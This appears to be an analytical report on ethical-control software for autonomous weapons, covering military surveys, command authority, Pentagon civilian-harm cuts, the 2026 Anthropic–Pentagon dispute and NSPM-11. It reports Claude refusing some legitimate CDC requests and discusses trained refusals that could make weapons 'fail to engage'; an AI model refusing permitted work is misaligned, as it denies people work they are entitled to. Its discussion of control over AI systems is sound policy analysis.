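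On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous technology and 0.68 for technology that shared control with a human. They also preferred shared control to fully manual operation. Regulation raised trust, and international rules raised it about as much as American ones. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust by 0.31 when they rose from almost none to the highest level in the experiment. Increasing the technology's contribution to the mission from medium to high raised trust by only about 0.05.

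The last comparison exaggerates how much officers value civilians over winning, because the range of civilian deaths was extreme, unlike the range of mission success. One officer would not trust a system that might kill 1,000 to 2,000 civilians to save at most two soldiers, but would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many Americans as it killed civilians. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that senior officers see protecting civilians as someone else's responsibility.

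Another officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". It's unclear whether this officer would also reject a governor that could only veto attacks. A machine with the final "go" can kill people whom no human chose to kill, while one with only the final "no-go" can't start an attack but can stop a necessary one. Lushenko didn't ask officers about these two powers separately, but a survey meant to predict how they would receive a governor would have to.

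Soldiers who might work beside these weapons have more practical worries. In *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave four questionnaires to more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, between December 2023 and September 2024. The researchers work for the Army centre that develops its guns and ammunition, and they approached many of the soldiers just after field exercises. In the 88 written answers about lethal autonomous weapons, opinions ranged from never using one to letting AI identify, target and attack by itself. The soldiers worried about battery life, bad weather and lost connections as well as about hitting friendly troops or civilians. They wanted an emergency stop and a weapon that could explain how it reached its conclusions.

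In written answers, some soldiers wanted at least 90 per cent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100 per cent for friendly forces and civilians. But when 22 soldiers said how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its report, the average was only 70 to 80 per cent. Somebody would have to set τ, the governor's threshold for certainty, to a figure like this. If the scores were well calibrated, an identification made with 75 per cent confidence would be wrong one time in four, which few of the soldiers asking for near-perfect accuracy would accept. Some of the lower figures may concern earlier steps, such as spotting a possible target, and 22 people is a very small group.

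Most of this is distrust that evidence could reduce. The soldiers asked for independent test results and the weapon's record of success and failure on similar missions. A supplier could provide both if an accepted test existed.

The idea that restraint is a disadvantage appears more clearly in Finland. For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 officers on the country's general staff course between 2023 and 2025, 69 per cent of those they invited. Many insisted that a human must always be responsible for lethal force. Yet many also rejected limiting AI to routine data collection, which some thought would give the enemy the advantage, and this view was markedly stronger in autumn 2025. The two positions are compatible because the officers were rejecting a ban on whole categories of use, and several preferred limits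 set case by case according to how reliable and secure a system is. A governor that vets individual shots might suit them better than a rule restricting AI to data collection.

### Command authority and the duty to refuse

The most principled objection to a governor concerns command, because armies make one person answerable for what a unit does. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, describes the commander of a battlegroup (a mixed force of tanks, infantry, artillery and engineers) as "ultimately accountable" for its successes and failures, whatever staff and technology support them. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine likewise holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, whatever automated tools they use.

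Suppose an enemy rocket launcher is about to fire on a base. The commander orders a drone to destroy it, but the drone is only 78 per cent certain of its target and the governor's threshold is 80. The governor blocks the strike, and the rockets kill twelve people. The commander has to explain those deaths, although the decision depended on a threshold that somebody else may have set months earlier. This looks like divided authority to an officer who has spent twenty years learning to take responsibility.

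Commanders already work with subordinates who can refuse. American soldiers must obey lawful orders but refuse clearly illegal ones, such as an order to shoot prisoners. This duty doesn't divide command, because the commander never had the authority to order a crime. The same is true of a governor that blocks a weapon from firing on prisoners.

The comparison supports the case for the governor less in doubtful cases. Soldiers generally presume that an order is lawful unless it clearly isn't, whereas Arkin's governor holds fire unless the target has been identified with enough certainty and an obligation to attack applies. A soldier who hesitates can take in new facts over the radio ("we've had eyes on that launcher since dawn"), but software can use them only if its designers provided a way to enter them. A soldier who wrongly refuses can face a court martial, whereas responsibility for a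 governor's mistakes falls on the people who wrote and approved its rules. Arkin's override would let the commander insist, but it might come too late to protect the people on the base.

The strength of the complaint about divided authority also depends on who set the limit. If the commander chose the 80 per cent threshold that morning, the refusal carries out the commander's own earlier order. If a general chose it, the commander had no right to go below it anyway, just as with rules of engagement. The software then gives the general firmer control than a written order would, though it can frustrate the commander. The complaint is far stronger when the limit comes from outside the forces, for instance from the company that supplied the software.

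The argument from command is thus a good reason to reject a governor that refuses in doubtful cases under rules the commander can't change, but a poor reason to reject one that blocks only plainly illegal attacks. People with military experience also don't seem to hold the commander solely responsible. In Moshkina and Arkin's survey, they blamed the designer of an autonomous robot about as often as they blamed senior commanders.

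### Signals from the Pentagon's leadership

Officers also take cues from their superiors, and recent cues conflict. The Pentagon's April 2026 doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human starting each action. In a new chapter on the future, the Pentagon foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also calls for clear ethical guidelines and includes new material on reducing civilian harm.

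A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the changes came from several years of exercises, wargames and other lessons. A Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This is consistent with the doctrine if the official was describing the present. The chapter on the future matters more for ethical-control software. Once AI starts the action, the human's main job is to stop bad actions, and a person monitoring many weapons would have a much stronger reason to want a governor than someone who approves each shot.

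Hegseth's language suggests that he sees restraint as a drawback. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* (2026) quotes his calls for "maximum lethality" and his scorn for "stupid rules of engagement". Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch replied that lethality as the sole aim is "inherently incompatible with civilian protection".

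Hegseth's position has a serious argument behind it, since a soldier who waits to be sure of a target may be killed. The argument applies less well to a drone, which has no crew to lose and can let a doubtful target shoot first. But other soldiers may depend on the drone's shot, as they do in the rocket example.

The Pentagon has also cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. In 2022 it adopted a plan of 133 actions to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better, and then set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the department had made progress by February 2025, but had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives by September 2025, when the plan was due to finish. Some of the delay predated Hegseth. Components had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee didn't settle who was responsible for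 each action until December 2024.

In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed closing or shrinking the centre. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the work stopped anyway. The steering committee stopped meeting, staff left or moved to other jobs, and the Army ended funding for a database of civilian harm, which testers had so far found unusable. The Pentagon also asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre to exist.

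The centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to its annual report, as described in The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). At Central Command, which ran the war on Iran, a team of ten shrank to one person.

The Pentagon says it has restructured this work and still obeys the law. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, told the inspector general in December 2025 that the centre was still operating with full-time staff. He saw no need for a special plan to ensure compliance, but thought that the centre and related policy should reflect "the current leadership's priorities and direction". He expected the policy review to finish by the end of 2026. The Joint Staff replied that it already works with the centre to pass on lessons from past incidents, and that rushing this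 work could make the lessons worse.

The inspector general concluded that the department may not comply with its policy, because it lacks many of the people and tools the policy depends on. Critics go further. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told an Army leader at a hearing that the service was breaking the law, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. Crow and Warren, two Democratic members of Congress, cited reports that about 90 per cent of the effort was gone. Wes Bryant, whom the Pentagon pushed out as the centre's chief of harm assessments, called the inspector general's report a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026).

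These cuts probably make it harder to find a sponsor for a governor today, and they remove some of the people who could have supplied it with information about civilians or investigated its mistakes. They can't explain the slow adoption in earlier years. From 2022 to 2024 the Pentagon's leadership pushed hard for civilian protection, yet no service is known to have asked for a governor.

Meanwhile, the shrunken centre has produced a prototype AI assistant that helps staff analyse where civilians are and what they depend on. In one Army exercise it cut the time needed for these assessments by 97 per cent, though that figure doesn't measure their accuracy. Several more Army units have asked for access, which suggests that some units welcome software that gives them information about civilians, as long as they still decide whether to fire.

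### The military case for restraint

Arkin has made his case to military audiences by comparing machines with soldiers in combat. In a lecture reported in the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Behavior in Lethal Autonomous Systems Expert Lectures at NPS*, he pointed out that fear, hate and the desire for revenge affect people in combat but not machines. He conceded that some systems would fail, but argued that they would be a success if they made fewer mistakes than humans do.

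Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* bases the comparison on a 2006 US Army medical survey from the Iraq war. Troops in the survey admitted to war crimes, reported seeing others commit them, and often didn't know what counted as a war crime. The paper cites the American attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 as a case where a governor would have held fire and warned any operator who tried to override it. This claim is plausible if the drone's rules included the hospital's coordinates or the drone's camera recognised the emblem on the roof.

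A commander has more selfish reasons to want such a block. It could prevent an attack that would put the commander on trial, and it might spare the people involved from living with a terrible mistake. In Moshkina and Arkin's survey, 62 per cent of the military respondents thought that robots would significantly reduce psychological trauma among soldiers, though the question was about robots in general, not governors.

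The best evidence that restraint has military value comes from Joint Staff and command officials, who told the inspector general that cutting civilian-harm work raises the risk of failed strikes, damaged alliances, lost legitimacy, stronger local resistance and longer wars. They also said that hitting the wrong target wastes munitions and takes staff away from their other duties. These officials had programmes to defend, and the inspector general didn't measure the effects they described. Still, their reasoning is sound, because a missile used on a farmhouse can't be fired at a tank, and the farmer's surviving sons may join the enemy.

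An officer could want ethical-control software for its other benefits without caring much about ethics, but crews would notice a blocked shot sooner than any of those benefits.

### The fear of making the weapons respectable

Some opponents of autonomous weapons dislike the governor for the opposite reason. In *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, Fleischman expects the software to fail and suggests that it may really serve as a "salve to the consciences" of the people who build the weapons. He wants computer scientists to condemn the research, which he compares to the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile shield the United States planned in the 1980s. The software engineer David Parnas publicly withdrew from that project.

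The worry doesn't depend on the governor being useless. Even a fairly good one might persuade a parliament to approve weapons that it would otherwise have refused. Suppose the software prevents a share r of unlawful attacks, but its reassuring effect multiplies the number of attacks by k. The total number of unlawful attacks then rises if:

k × (1 − r) > 1

A governor that stops 95 per cent of unlawful attacks would do net harm only if it led to more than 20 times as many attacks. But if it shares the weapon's poor cameras and stops only about a quarter, as in the earlier example, about a third more attacks would be enough. Fleischman's objection is therefore strongest when the software is weak but well publicised.

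Arkin replies, in the Naval Postgraduate School lecture, that "lethal autonomy is already here". If forces will field the weapons anyway, k stays close to 1 and almost any working governor helps. The formula also leaves out the attacks by soldiers that the weapons may replace. If the weapons break the law less often than those soldiers would have, using more of them could reduce overall harm. But 69 per cent of the respondents in Moshkina and Arkin's survey thought that robots would make wars easier to start, and the harm from an extra war could outweigh a large reduction in unlawful attacks.

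So far, armed forces have made little visible use of the governor to make autonomous weapons seem respectable. When reporters ask about these weapons, Pentagon officials talk about the human in the loop, not ethical software. If the governor were effective for this purpose, an army looking for approval would have had good reason to buy one, or at least to advertise it. Armed forces could start using it this way if AI begins launching attacks by itself and officials can no longer point to a person who approved each one.

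## Who may set limits that the software enforces

Four parties can set a rule that stops a drone from attacking hospitals. The commander can put it in that day's orders, the defence ministry can make it standing policy, the manufacturer can build it into the drone, or the company behind the drone's AI model can train the model to refuse. Each version blocks the same attack, but different people can lift it. Suppose enemy soldiers start firing from the hospital and it loses its legal protection. The commander can change the day's orders within minutes, while changing the policy may require a call to the ministry. Removing the manufacturer's rule may require new software from a company in another country, and removing the model's refusal may require a new model.

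A buyer may therefore accept a rule from a general and reject the same rule from a supplier. This difference was central to a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models.

### A contract for "any lawful use"

Claude is a large language model, a program that is trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions and carry out tasks with little supervision. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted that Claude could in principle classify an object as a target, determine that the conditions for an attack were met and launch a weapon.

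US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) describes what followed, drawing mostly on undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for military work always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon still gave the company an agreement in July 2025 worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn, during talks about adding Claude to an AI platform for Pentagon staff, officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

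Hegseth turned the demand into general policy on 9 January 2026, in an AI strategy memo from the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War (2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told staff to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite behave as people intend.

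An "any lawful use" clause removes only a supplier's limits that are stricter than the law. The law of armed conflict still applies, and commanders can still issue narrower rules of engagement. US policy allows autonomous weapons that pass the required reviews, so the clause would have let the Pentagon build one using Claude.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected mainly that Claude wasn't reliable enough. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but argued that current AI couldn't safely power them. Sharkey had made much the same complaint about robots in 2012, but Amodei was making it about his own company's product. In an email to the Pentagon, he said the limits came from knowing how the models fail and not from "second-guessing" military expertise.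 Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so its case wasn't purely technical.

### The Pentagon's measures

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic, whose account the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

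If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Or he might try to get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Lin later found it hard to reconcile the two threats, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

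Amodei refused the Pentagon's demands on 26 February. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) quotes his complaint that the Pentagon's latest contract language "made virtually no progress" on either use. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for those purposes.

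At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and announced that no military contractor could do business with it. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

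The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here," and asked for one wording change. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, reprints the email and takes the remaining disagreement to be about surveillance. If so, the two sides' last disagreement wasn't about autonomous weapons.

Accounts of a December 2025 meeting also differ. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon there that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans, which he described as demanding an "approval role" in operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage terms, and treated the remark as an offer to make exceptions. Both descriptions could be accurate, because an exception would have loosened the ban, but an officer with rockets about to land on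 a base would be unlikely to want to call a software company for permission.

In the second episode, an Anthropic executive reportedly asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Defence officials then wondered whether they could rely on Claude in the next operation. Amodei told them the company had no objection to that use.

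### What Anthropic could control

Anthropic limits Claude in three ways: training, safeguards that can intervene during use, and terms of use. The safeguards on Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, could record risk scores but not block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The company also had no technical means of enforcing its terms there, because once it had delivered a model, it couldn't read the Pentagon's requests, alter the model or shut it down. The government at first claimed otherwise but later dropped the point.

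The ban on autonomous weapons was therefore a promise in a contract. It wasn't ethical-control software, because it couldn't prevent a weapon from firing. The Pentagon's remaining worry was that Anthropic would train a future model to enforce the promise.

That worry had some basis. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological weapons, and to follow a written "constitution" of broader principles. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The episode shows that a model trained for the public can get in the way of legitimate government work, though it doesn't show that Anthropic would sabotage a military customer.

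### Two courts, two definitions

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court and won only one of the cases. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, denied the company a fair hearing and exceeded its powers under the law used for the first designation. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found that the government's only remaining argument specific to Anthropic was that it no longer trusted the company.

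On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court also relied on the company's theoretical ability to supply updates.

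Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a national security label.

Taken literally, the majority's reading would cover the ethical governor, because the governor is designed to make a weapon fail to engage in some cases. A supplier would be fairly safe if the Pentagon had ordered the governor and approved its rules. A supplier that added one on its own initiative, or refused to remove a rule, would be in much the same position as Anthropic.

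Neither court decided whether Anthropic's limits were wise. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, so even her ruling would let it reject a drone because it disliked the manufacturer's rules. The courts disagreed over what else the government may do to a supplier that refuses to change its rules.

### The position in late 2026

By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It was also starting to use military-tuned models.

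On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). No decision was public by the end of November.

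Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him saying that the company's terms forbid using Claude for battlefield management or weapons development. RedState's account of the appeals court's opinion contradicts him on weapons development, which it lists among the uses that Anthropic allowed.

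### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

NSPM-11, Trump's June 2026 memorandum, turned the Pentagon's position into policy for every supplier. It requires agencies to ensure that no company "possesses the capability" to block, disable or degrade an AI system that US personnel depend on, or to materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

The sentence is ambiguous because the words about approval may apply to everything in the list or only to modifications. On the first reading, the government could knowingly buy a weapon with a supplier's limits built in. On the second, a supplier could not hold the power to disable a system even with the government's consent.

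The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies, so one refusal might not be enough to lose a contract. The clause also covers subcontractors, and a company making governors would probably be one, selling them to a drone manufacturer rather than directly to the Pentagon. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell tells clients that it expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements.

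For the research it prioritises, the memorandum defines "steerability" as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives", and "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A governor fits the definition of controllability well, because it monitors what a weapon is about to do and blocks some of those actions. It also fits the definition of steerability if the objectives include sparing civilians.

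Neither definition specifies whose objectives count or whether they should make a weapon more restrained. Steerability research therefore includes both training a model to follow a no-strike list and removing its refusals. The memorandum mentions constitutional protections as part of the purpose of this research, but *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, dismisses its language on rights as "lip service". The government would probably fund a governor under this clause only if it controlled the result.

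### Which designs would fit

| Design | Who can change the rules after delivery | Fits NSPM-11? | Fits "any lawful use"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules set and changed by the government | The government | Yes | Yes |
| Rules a supplier fixes at the factory | Nobody, without new software | Perhaps, if the government approved them | Only if no stricter than the law |
| Rules a supplier can change remotely | The supplier | Only if the government must approve each change | Only if no stricter than the law |
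| Refusals a supplier trains into a model | The supplier, by training a new model | Doubtful | Only if no stricter than the law |

Arkin's governor belongs in the first row if the service controls its database and government lawyers hold both keys needed to change the permanent constraints. The Navy project's checked orders also belong there, because the Navy's own staff write and approve them.

But ownership on paper isn't enough. The governor blocks attacks on targets "near" a cultural landmark, and somebody has to define "near" in metres. If that distance is hidden in the supplier's code, the supplier has set part of the rule. The service must be able to read and change that distance without the supplier's help. The January memo may make this easier, because it requires programme managers to buy AI with interfaces that other companies can connect to without the main contractor. A small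 company could then add a governor to someone else's drone, and the service could later replace it with a competitor's.

It is harder to say whether a manufacturer may fix rules at the factory. Suppose it builds in an absolute ban on bombing hospitals, tells the Pentagon about it and then has no further control over the drone. The ban arguably complies with NSPM-11 because the manufacturer no longer has any power over the weapon. It would still violate an "any lawful use" clause, because it leaves out the legal exception for hospitals that the enemy fights from. A ban on shooting prisoners would comply with the clause, since no lawful use requires shooting them. A manufacturer's rule is therefore easiest to accept when it adds least to the law, although such a rule could still prevent a crime or a mistake.

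Refusals that a model learns in training raise a technical problem as well as a question of ownership. They are not stored as a list that an officer can read, as a governor's rules are, and nobody can remove one by deleting a line. The developers can train the model further, but that may change its behaviour in other situations.

Testing can partly make up for this. A delivered model doesn't change by itself, and the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before approving it. To be 95 per cent confident that a model refuses fewer than one lawful request in 1,000, testers would have to try about 3,000 without seeing a refusal, by the same calculation as for a unit's lawful shots. A computer can run the requests quickly, but people have to write realistic ones and agree that each is lawful. The result would also apply only to the mix of requests tested, so a model could pass and still refuse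 most requests of one rare and important kind. Testers would have to repeat the work for every new model, and Hegseth's January memo calls for the latest models to reach troops within 30 days of public release, which would limit how much the Pentagon could learn about what each one refuses.

The government could avoid the question of ownership by training the refusals itself, since NSPM-11 lets agencies customise commercial models or develop their own. But a commander still couldn't change a trained refusal minutes before an attack. A governor with a readable list is the better design for limits that change from mission to mission, whoever owns it.

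### Ethical control or private control

Most of the evidence suggests that the Pentagon objected to private control. Hegseth complained about a veto, not about restricting autonomous weapons. After the September ruling, Michael celebrated that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". The Pentagon also said it had no plans for the uses it was fighting to permit, which makes sense if it cared more about the principle than about the weapons.

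Its dealings with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, support the same conclusion. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts allow no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted a limit from OpenAI much like the one it rejected from Anthropic. OpenAI's summary does not make clear whether the ban is absolute or depends on laws and policies that the government can change. If it depends on them, the government still controls the limit. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". Lin's ruling suggests another reason for the different treatment, that officials singled out Anthropic for criticising them in public.

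The Pentagon also seems impatient with restraint itself. Hegseth put the "any lawful use" order in a section of the January memo that contrasts "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" in responsible AI, and he proposed no government limits to replace those set by suppliers. If the only problem were that private companies set the limits, the Pentagon could have written its own rule against running autonomous weapons on unreliable models and asked for software to enforce it. Officials might reply that Directive 3000.09 already deals with reliability through testing and review.

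The Pentagon has a good argument for not letting suppliers set the limits. Voters can remove a president but not a company's board, and soldiers would be in danger if the software blocked an attack at the wrong moment. A drone may also contain software from several companies. If each company added its own ethical limits, the drone would fire only when every set of limits allowed it, and no commander could easily predict when that would be.

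The case for a supplier's limit is that the customer can't remove it. A governor run entirely by the Pentagon would hold a crew to the Pentagon's rules, but it would offer no protection if the Pentagon's leaders loosened those rules or ordered something illegal. Some people want ethical-control software for that situation, and a design that satisfies NSPM-11 can't provide that protection. Such a design could still prevent more ordinary failures, such as a tired crew's mistake or a badly aimed bomb.

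The dispute with Anthropic can't explain why nobody fielded Arkin's governor between 2009 and 2025. His design gave the armed forces control of the rules and the override, so the Pentagon's complaint about private vetoes wouldn't have applied to it. The complaint also wouldn't prevent a service from ordering such a governor now and putting its own lawyers in control of it.

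## Constraint software that armed forces did adopt

The US Air Force already has software that takes control of an F-16 from the pilot and pulls it up if it is about to hit the ground. American targeting staff also have to check planned strikes against a list of protected sites and estimate the harm to civilians, usually with standard software. These examples suggest that armed forces will sometimes let a machine overrule a person and that they have some interest in protecting civilians.

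### Pulling up a fighter jet

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects pilots who are about to fly a working aircraft into the ground. This can happen when a pilot blacks out in a hard turn, or concentrates on a target and doesn't notice the ground approaching. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The share of deaths is probably higher because pilots can often eject from a burning jet but won't eject from one that seems fine.

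The software compares the aircraft's path with the height of the ground ahead and pulls the aircraft up if a crash is imminent. It runs without any action from the pilot, who can override it, according to Defence Blog.

Fighter pilots often fly at the ground on purpose, to attack a target or stay below radar. Software that kept interrupting them would be dangerous, and they would soon want it switched off. In its published design rules, Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, therefore says the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision.

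A rough calculation shows why the software can follow this rule and still save the pilot. Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, and the software can pull out at five times the force of gravity. The jet then follows roughly the arc of a circle with this radius:

r = v² / (g × (5 − 1)) = 200² / (9.8 × 4) ≈ 1,020 metres

The height it loses before it levels off is:

r × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 137 metres

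The jet is descending at 100 metres per second, so the software could in principle wait until about 1.4 seconds before impact to act. A real system would have to act somewhat earlier to allow for delays and errors in its map. Even so, a pilot who meant to pull out would normally have started by then, so the software should rarely act against a conscious pilot's wishes.

The Air Force Research Laboratory developed the automatic ground collision avoidance system with NASA and Skunk Works, the advanced projects division of Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16. Early versions flew on an experimental F-16 in the 1980s, and the Air Force fielded the system on two versions of the F-16 in 2014, so even this system took about thirty years to reach ordinary squadrons. It moved to the F-35 in 2019, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, and Weber expects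 it to protect more than 3,200 of those jets eventually.

The highest published count, in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, is 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved by the system. One of the pilots was a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness in flight. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes the trainee's later meeting with members of the squadron that had tested the system. Few developers get such clear feedback, and Arkin's group got almost none on the governor.

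The laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. If that is right and such crashes cause 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of those deaths. The 98 per cent figure is a developer's estimate of its own product's performance, but the saved aircraft are good evidence that the system works outside a simulator.

Even this success didn't spread by itself. A national commission on military aviation safety praised the system's move from the laboratory into use, but still urged the services to adopt "additional requirements to give greater priority to human safety", including collision avoidance. The system had already saved 11 pilots when the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* quoted the recommendation. The commission evidently didn't expect a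 good record to get such systems adopted without a formal requirement.

### No-strike lists and collateral-damage estimates

In February 2009, seven months before Arkin submitted his final report on the governor, the Pentagon merged two sets of 2007 rules on protecting civilians from air strikes and artillery. One covered the no-strike list and the other a method for estimating civilian harm. The merged rules, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), required the services to provide a standard software tool for the estimates and listed two authorised programs, the Joint Automated Deep Operations Coordination System and the Fast Assessment Strike Tool-Collateral Damage.

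The US military's senior leaders made the method compulsory. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) states that combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region, "must apply" the method when they evaluate proportionality and military necessity.

Each regional commander is responsible for a no-strike list, kept in a national database. The most sensitive category includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, refugee camps and dams, and a second category covers sites such as housing, markets and power stations. Staff must check every target against the latest list before an attack. Normally only the regional commander or a designated representative may change a site's status, for example if the enemy starts storing weapons in a school.

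Troops under fire from a protected site don't have to wait for that change before they shoot back. Commanders can also skip it when the attack can't wait and intelligence confirms that the enemy is using the site. In Arkin's governor, a ban on hitting hospitals had no such exceptions, so an operator would have had to override the ban.

The estimate consists of five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Is anything protected within range of the weapon's effects? Would another weapon or method of attack reduce the harm and still do the job? If not, how many civilians will the attack kill or injure? Is that excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does someone more senior have to decide? Arkin's routine goes through much the same steps, but in this estimate people answer the questions.

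Analysts work through up to five levels. At each of the first four, they draw a hazard area around the target or the aiming point and look for anything protected inside it. If they find nothing, the result is "low" and the analysis stops there. If they find something, they go to the next level, which puts more restrictions on the attack:

| Level | What the analyst checks | What a "low" result allows |
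|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether anything protected lies within the largest hazard radius of almost any US conventional weapon | An attack with no added restrictions |
| 2 | The hazard around each aiming point from precision-guided weapons in general | An attack with a precision-guided weapon |
| 3 | The hazard from a particular weapon and fuse | An attack with that weapon and fuse |
| 4 | Blast damage to nearby buildings | An attack with tighter limits, such as a bomb that explodes underground or inside the target |
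| 5 | The number of civilian casualties | An attack, if the estimate doesn't exceed the limit in the rules of engagement |

The radii allow for some risk. At the first three levels, an unprotected person at the edge of the area has just under a 10 per cent chance of being seriously wounded. At level 4, nearby buildings should suffer less than 1 per cent structural damage.

Level 5 relies on a simple multiplication:

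Expected casualties = area affected × people per unit of area × casualty factor

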